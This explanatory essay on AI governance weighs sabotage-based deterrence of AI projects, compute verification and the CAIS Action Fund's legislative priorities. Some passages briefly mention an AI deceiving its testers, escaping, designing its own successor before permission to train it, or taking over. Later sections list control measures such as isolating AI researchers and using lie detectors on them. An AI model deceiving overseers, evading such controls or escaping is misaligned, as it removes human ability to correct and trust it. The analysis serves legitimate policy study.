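Wildeford and Delaney warn that an advanced AI system could imitate another country's coding style and ways of communicating, so a victim of sabotage might retaliate against the wrong state. The risk of sabotage may deter a project no matter who the saboteur is, but preventing a war also requires the victim to know whom to blame, or at least to hold back when it doesn't know.

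A third country could exploit the confusion. Delaney and the defenders of MAIM single out Russia, which has a weak AI industry and therefore little to lose if everyone's projects fail. If Russia damaged an American training run and left Chinese-looking code behind, it would slow the leader and might also set its two strongest competitors against each other.

Using sabotage as a warning also conflicts with keeping it hidden. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early, mild attacks can tell a rival that it has crossed a line. But *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends cyberattacks partly because some of them leave few signs. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, so engineers may mistake an attack for a software bug, in which case it delays the project without warning anybody. If the saboteur makes its responsibility clear, the rival gets the warning but also knows whom to retaliate against.

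### When the victim answers with ordinary war

A country whose AI projects are sabotaged may retaliate with a different kind of attack. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so an attack on it may look more serious than the attacker intended. Missile attacks would be the hardest to keep limited, because most Chinese missiles that can reach the American mainland carry nuclear warheads, and officers watching one approach could not tell that it was meant only for a data centre.

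The main reply to this objection is the escalation ladder, in which a state would start with cyberattacks and leave time for talks. This helps only if the victim believes worse attacks would follow. Delaney points out that China has issued many "final warnings" with little consequence, so American leaders might ignore a real one. He also thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan. MAIM may therefore be most likely to operate when escalation is hardest to control.

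Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja say that description better fits a bid for total dominance and that sabotage can be self-defence. The United Nations Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Some lawyers accept force against an imminent attack, but a state would struggle to show that a research project met that standard. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials come to understand the stakes.

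### Hiding, lying and unequal exposure

The threat of sabotage gives every state a reason to hide its AI work. Arnold expects states to be extremely secretive and to spread false information that makes their AI look weaker than it is. If a rival discovered the deception, it might conclude that the other state was hiding a bid for dominance. The purpose of spying is also ambiguous, because stolen documents that reveal a rival's progress can help the thief overtake it.

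The two leading countries would not be equally exposed. Chinese laboratories may be harder to spy on, but Arnold notes that Chinese companies reveal a good deal by publishing their models. The difference in hardware is easier to measure. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the central estimate, equivalent to more than a million H100s. Two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

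If each country destroyed the other's largest site, the United States would lose about 14 times as much computing power as China. China would still have several other sites of similar size, and Horinger had used only about 11% of the stock of Huawei's 910C chips. The gap may widen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, but Epoch AI also found that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued, the record would be about five million H100-equivalents by then, and Horinger would have less than 3% of that. China could also build a larger site elsewhere.

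MAIM would therefore restrain the United States more than China, at least while a bid for AI dominance depends on computing power. American leaders would give up a race they have a better chance of winning and leave the more valuable targets exposed. Wildeford and Delaney likewise write that MAIM would lock in the current balance of power and that Washington may not want to give up a possible bid for dominance. A supporter can answer that the United States would also avoid a war and a loss of control, and that avoiding these matters more than keeping a lead.

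States with weak AI industries are the most dangerous case. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. This gives leading AI states a reason not to make their projects completely secure, though that is an uncomfortable argument to make to voters.

### What critics would do instead

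The long-run goal of Hendrycks and colleagues is closest to a verified treaty. MIRI, which prefers earlier limits on chips and data centres, sees potential in combining threats with inducements, such as credible promises to share the benefits of AI. It also warns that any openness a state granted under coercion would need the closest scrutiny.

Besides making the no-attack promise that Mazarr proposes, the United States and China would work together on shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. They would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that look like an attempt to subjugate others. Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough, because the two governments don't trust each other enough.

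His proposal therefore relies most on resilience. Besides dispersing and hardening its data centres, the United States would strengthen power grids and cybersecurity, prepare people to cope with disruption, and keep up with the leading AI. Frelinger and Mueller likewise want to avoid disaster on the way to advanced AI without trying to win the race or slow it down.

Mazarr's advice depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields. No single moment would then give one country absolute power, and a resilient rival could keep up. If AI research suddenly sped up tenfold, resilience would protect a country's data centres but would not stop its rival from pulling ahead.

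Resilience also conflicts with MAIM. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a regime based on sabotage is stable only if each side can see the other's projects and disable them, and that states could strengthen these abilities. Dispersal and hardening would weaken both abilities. Adopting resilience could be dangerous while a rival still thinks in terms of MAIM. American bunkers built for reassurance would look to China like preparations for a bid, and the calculation above shows why China might then attack before they were finished. Before building them, the United States would have to promise not to attack, and China would have to believe the promise.

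Wildeford and Delaney consider a harsher option, in which the United States would commit to massive retaliation, harden its projects and deliberately make them hard to assess. They call this option risky but see no obvious reason to think it is riskier than MAIM would be without strong coordination on red lines and escalation.

### What researchers can verify so far

Several of these proposals depend on verification, which has advanced furthest on hardware. Cottier and Bye used commercial satellite images to count the cooling units on Horinger's roofs, and estimated that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to their computers. Water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured blurs where fans were turning also showed that some buildings were operating. This is useful detail for people with no access to the site, but their highest estimate of its computing power was still about four times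 their lowest. The images also could not show what the chips were calculating, so an intelligence recursion might look much the same as a chatbot service.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. In July 2025 a report led by the researcher Mauricio Baker identified six largely independent ways to check compliance with an AI agreement, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. Using several at once would force a cheating state to defeat all of them. But engineers had not yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies. That September, Hendrycks and Khoja described the research as "early yet promising".

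Working prototypes can locate chips, but a chip can be where it should be and still be used in a forbidden project. There is no known case of rival governments letting an AI inspector into a frontier data centre. Delaney thinks a lasting MAIM regime depends on verification, because a state that cannot confirm its rival's compliance has a reason to break out first. He recommends funding verification research whatever one thinks of MAIM, since it would also make a negotiated pause enforceable.

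### What governments have said

No government is known to have adopted MAIM or formally rejected it. The debate has been mainly among researchers, especially at CAIS, RAND, MIRI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Delaney works. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains no doctrine of mutual sabotage, although the Action Fund had recommended the deterrence plan. In the Action Plan's opening message, President Trump called global technological dominance a national security imperative, which a Chinese official could easily read as the kind of aim MAIM is meant to deter.

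China has publicly emphasized cooperation. In Shanghai the same month, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organization for AI cooperation. Mazarr finds that neither side seems to think in MAIM's terms so far, but says this could change if an obvious threshold appeared on the way to superintelligence.

Armed forces may have secret plans to disable foreign data centres, but such plans would not amount to MAIM, because a threat deters only governments that know about it.

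## Checking the asks against the four sources

A legislator who accepts CAIS's account of the four sources can look for a measure against each one in the 2023 paper, SB 1047, *Superintelligence Strategy* and the Action Fund's current priorities. Many measures act on several sources, so this section lists each measure under the source it affects most.

| Source | 2023 paper | SB 1047 | 2025 strategy paper | Action Fund's current priorities |
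|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Restricted access, customer checks, biosecurity, liability | Tests and safeguards before release, customer checks at large clusters | Chip tracking, safeguards, customer checks, government tests, no open weights for expert virologists | Chip controls, safeguards, know-your-customer reporting |
| AI race | Binding safety rules, treaties, human control of nuclear launches, perhaps a CERN-like project | One standard for all large developers, with no effect on military competition | Deterrence by sabotage, crisis hotlines | None that slows a race; work on international standards comes closest |
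| Organizational risks | Red teams, proof of safety, risk officers, audits, information security | Safety protocol, yearly audit, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Information security, checks on insiders | None by name; whistleblower protection helps |
| Rogue AIs | Limits on risky uses, international off-switch, research on control | Full shutdown, tests for harm by autonomous models | Deterrence of intelligence recursion, containment, legal duties for AI agents | None by name |

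Chips account for much of the change. In the 2023 paper, only the suggestion about restricting access to dangerous models, one of 24, involves chips. Of the 12 requests the CAIS Action Fund lists under its four priorities, seven do: three on making chips in America, three on controlling who gets them, and one on coordinating those controls with other countries.

Duties on AI developers were the core of SB 1047, but only three of the fund's 12 requests govern how AI companies behave, and the fund lists all three under malicious use. Its whistleblower request covers people who disclose "potential AI-related security threats". To be covered, an employee who discovered that a model was deceiving its testers, with no attacker involved, would have to argue that this was a security threat.

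The fund's list has no request aimed specifically at rogue AI or at accidents inside companies, but SB 1047 dealt with both. The first incident it listed that a company might have to report was a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request. The bill also required companies to explain how their tests accounted for the possibility that a model could help create another dangerous model. This is close to the concern about intelligence recursion that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang raised a few months later.

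The priorities page leaves out some of the CAIS Action Fund's requests that would partly fill the gap on organizational risks. In March 2025 the fund recommended stronger reporting requirements for frontier developers, and in September 2026 it signed the letter to Senate leaders that called for binding standards and independent audits.

### Where rogue AI went in 2025

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues match six national security threats with responses. Three of the six are ways of losing control of AI: somebody unleashes a dangerous agent, society gradually comes to depend on AI, or an intelligence recursion advances faster than its safeguards. They call these routes intentional, structural and accidental, the words the 2023 paper used for malicious use, the AI race and organizational risks. Three of the 2023 paper's causes are therefore kept as routes to loss of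 control. The six threats do not include ordinary accidents at AI companies, such as a leak caused by carelessness.

They would respond to an unleashed agent by keeping dangerous models away from rogue actors, and to a recursion with deterrence. To counter growing dependence, they suggest legal duties for AI agents, which would have to avoid lying, be loyal to the people they work for, and take reasonable care not to harm the public. AI forecasters would warn leaders where their decisions might lead. Each citizen might also receive a key to a share of the country's computing power, to use or lease out, so that people kept some bargaining power after AI had taken their jobs. The Action Fund's priorities include none of these ideas.

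In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave the CERN-like project one sentence, which grouped it with bids for a monopoly and said it "has gained less policymaker interest". Their main objection to such bids is that China would not wait quietly. That objection is much weaker against a project that includes China, so the only reason they give for passing over the joint version is that policymakers are less interested in it.

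"Superintelligence Strategy" does not wholly abandon joint development. Its conclusion imagines that, after a period of economic growth and better relations, countries could supervise a slow intelligence recursion together and negotiate how to share the benefits. Joint development was a way to prevent a race in the 2023 proposal, but in the 2025 paper it has to wait until deterrence has held the race back.

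### Why the requests changed

Hendrycks's publications contradict one possible explanation, that CAIS became less worried about rogue AI. In 2023, he and his colleagues wanted existential risk from AI to fall below 0.001% per century, or 10 in a million. In 2025, he and his new co-authors wanted governments to stay near the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. The first figure covers a century and the second a single decision, but neither suggests a relaxed attitude. In the 2025 paper, they also warned that if people started a recursion at full speed, losing control would be "highly likely and the default".

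Hendrycks's published views on remedies changed. In 2023 he suggested informal agreements as well as treaties, but in 2025 he and his colleagues wrote that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". They also no longer favoured licensing.

The inference that Newsom's veto of SB 1047 persuaded CAIS to ask less of developers has only weak support. *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared five months after the veto, but it calls for mandatory government tests of safeguards, while SB 1047 let companies run their own. It would also presume developers partly responsible for catastrophic misuse, while the bill required only reasonable care. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action suffered the same defeat and still went on to sponsor SB 53. The fund's priorities page is undated and could be older than the veto.

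In March 2025, two months after President Trump took office, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund responded to his administration's request for ideas by writing that the United States must "maintain our edge in the AI race". The three statements the fund posted that spring covered a wider range of topics than the three it has posted since, which all concern the Chip Security Act. It is reasonable to infer that the fund chose its words to suit the government it was addressing.

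The fund probably chose chips before Trump returned to office. The 2023 paper had already proposed tracking high-end chips "much like uranium" in reply to readers who feared that slowing AI down would require mass surveillance. Krovi, the fund's director, had worked on the CHIPS Act before he joined. The priorities page still asks for American leadership of an international network of AI safety institutes, which dates from the Biden years. The purpose of chip tracking has changed since 2023, when it was a way to slow everyone down. The fund now presents it mainly as a way to keep chips from China.

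Hendrycks is the only author the two papers share. The later one, written with Schmidt and Wang, looks at AI "through a national security lens" and calls for secure supplies of drones, which the earlier one did not. This outlook may have come from Schmidt and Wang, but nobody has published an account of who contributed what. Other people also worked on the paper. The acknowledgements thank Adam Khoja of CAIS for his "close involvement" and credit four others with work on the analysis or the draft.

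Departures may matter as much as arrivals. Woodside, a co-author of the 2023 paper, and Calvin both moved to groups that sponsored SB 53. The Action Fund may have specialized in chips partly because these allies were working on company conduct. This is also an inference, but both groups signed the September 2026 letter with the fund.

The difference in audience also explains part of the shift. The 2023 paper advised companies as well as governments, whereas the Action Fund lobbies Congress, which controls chip exports. But Congress could also require audits, so the audience does not explain why the priorities page leaves them out.

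The evidence best supports a documented change of mind about remedies, combined with a likely effort to appeal to Washington. The veto is the weakest of the four explanations.

### Competitiveness and the AI race

CAIS's 2023 paper called a failure to stop AI races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. Ideally, it said, there would be years of testing and adjustment between one generation of AI and the next. By 2025 the CAIS Action Fund wanted America to stay ahead in the race. It had also joined the coalition to speed up American science, and its announcement promised support for "bold, responsible investments in AI, compute, and scientific infrastructure". Science could speed up without faster development of frontier models, because researchers could make much of the progress by applying existing models to medicine or energy. But money for AI and computing power can pay for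 either, and the fund did not say how it would separate the two.

The case against racing does not depend on any single danger. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five catastrophic risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as capable as the best humans in every field:

- An AI system whose goals conflict with human values takes over.
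- A person or group uses an obedient system to dominate everyone else.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting there first.
- Many smaller disruptions add up until society collapses.
- People gradually hand power to systems that each do as they are told.

These risks rest on different assumptions, so a reader who rejects one has little reason to reject the rest. Making AI systems obedient would remove only the first risk. A race makes all five worse because it leaves less time for caution.

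Suppose, with invented figures, that each of five independent risks has a 5% chance of happening at a careful pace and a 10% chance in a race. The chance that at least one happens is then about 23% at the careful pace (1 − 0.95⁵) and 41% in the race (1 − 0.9⁵). A racing country that completely solved the problem of obedience would still face a 34% risk (1 − 0.9⁴), higher than the 23% for a careful country that had not solved it.

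Supporters of racing often reply that safety research needs advanced models to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that much of this research is useful only if a developer can stop when a test finds a danger, which is hard in a race. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

Countries must also consider what their rivals will do. On the usual view, a country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both sides race and 0 if only its rival does, so racing is always the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for a joint race to 1 because of its many risks, and the score for racing alone to 3 because a lead might not be large enough to dominate anyone. A country then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but if its rival races, it still scores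 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

These scores alone do not show that a country should hold back, since racing never does worse. The argument also depends on their claims that restraint makes a rival less likely to race and that cooperation brings its own benefits. They mention, but set aside, the possibility that extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory. If that lowered the score for both countries racing below 0, holding back would be better even against a rival that raced.

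The strategy paper's answer is to deter a race to superintelligence but let countries compete over chip production and drones. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that such a race would be disastrous, and compare several powers each gambling on superintelligence to "global Russian roulette". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that mutual sabotage is not racing, because it slows both sides, but doubt that it could last.

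Competition in these other areas also has dangers. The strategy paper's appendix measures competitiveness under the heading "improve relative power over other states", and countries cannot all gain relative power at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that large numbers of autonomous weapons could do great damage without crossing an obvious nuclear red line, and could attack the systems that command nuclear forces. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize some of this danger and recommend crisis hotlines and human approval for severe or escalatory attacks, but they think requiring approval for every small engagement may matter less.

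Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a racing country as one that tries above all to build AGI first, and so avoids limits on its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. The Action Fund's chip controls would slow China and leave America free to continue. But the fund has also asked for binding standards at home, so it does not support racing in this sense. A Chinese official who read only its statements on chips could easily think it does.

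The strategy paper describes chips that could run existing models freely but would need authorization to train new ones or join larger clusters. These chips could help separate the two contests, since a country could put millions of AI agents to work without being able to train their successors in secret. The separation would be imperfect, because AI models working as researchers could also run freely and design a successor while waiting for permission to train it. The fund's priorities do not include this kind of control.

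### Dropping one source at a time

Few lawmakers will find all four sources equally convincing. A lawmaker who rejects one source may still support a measure that other sources justify, but will not support a measure that depends on that source alone. The entries below are judgements about whether a good reason for each measure remains if one source is rejected.

| Measure | Without malicious use | Without the AI race | Without organizational risks | Without rogue AI |
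|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on models, customer checks | Mostly falls | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| No open weights for the most dangerous models | Mostly falls | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Location checks on chips | Weaker | Weaker | Stands | Stands |
| Audits, incident reports | Stands | Stands | Weaker | Stands |
| Whistleblower protection | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Stands | Falls | Stands | Weaker |
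| Emergency shutdown | Stands | Stands | Stands | Weaker |
| Limits on open-ended tasks, research on control | Stands | Stands | Stands | Falls |
| American chip plants | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands |

Without the risk of malicious use, the Action Fund would lose most of its case for regulating AI companies. Chip controls would still be useful because governments could use them to check one another's AI projects.

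Removing the AI race would weaken the strategy paper's case the most, because nobody would be tempted to make a bid for dominance that would need deterring. Safety rules for companies would still be useful, but making them binding would matter less, since a careful company would no longer lose ground to a careless one.

Ten of the 24 suggestions in the 2023 paper address organizational risks, but removing that source would do little to weaken the case for the asks. Companies would still have reason to secure their models against theft even if no one inside ever made a mistake, and to report incidents because a model might act on its own. Measures about how a company runs itself, such as having a chief risk officer, would lose the most support.

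All 12 of the Action Fund's requests are still justified if rogue AI is left out of the four risks. A senator who considers the idea science fiction can support the whole list, which is probably an advantage in Congress. However, limits on open-ended tasks would lose their justification, as would much of the strategy paper's plan for controlling a recursion: cutting the AIs that do the research off from the internet, using lie detectors on them, and having people review their work, even though that would hold the research to human speed. Deterrence would still have a purpose but would be harder, because a government that does not fear losing control has less reason to hold back.

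American chip plants appear in every column because none of the four sources supports them. The fund's case for them rests on a possible invasion of Taiwan and on national strength. A reader can find that case convincing without believing that AI could cause a catastrophe. Someone worried mainly about an AI race might even oppose the plants, because they would supply it with more chips.

Little on the fund's list addresses rogue AI. A chip registry would help officials find the machines an escaped system might be running on, and whistleblowers could report warning signs. But no request on the list would require developers to be able to shut down their models, a requirement SB 1047 would have imposed.
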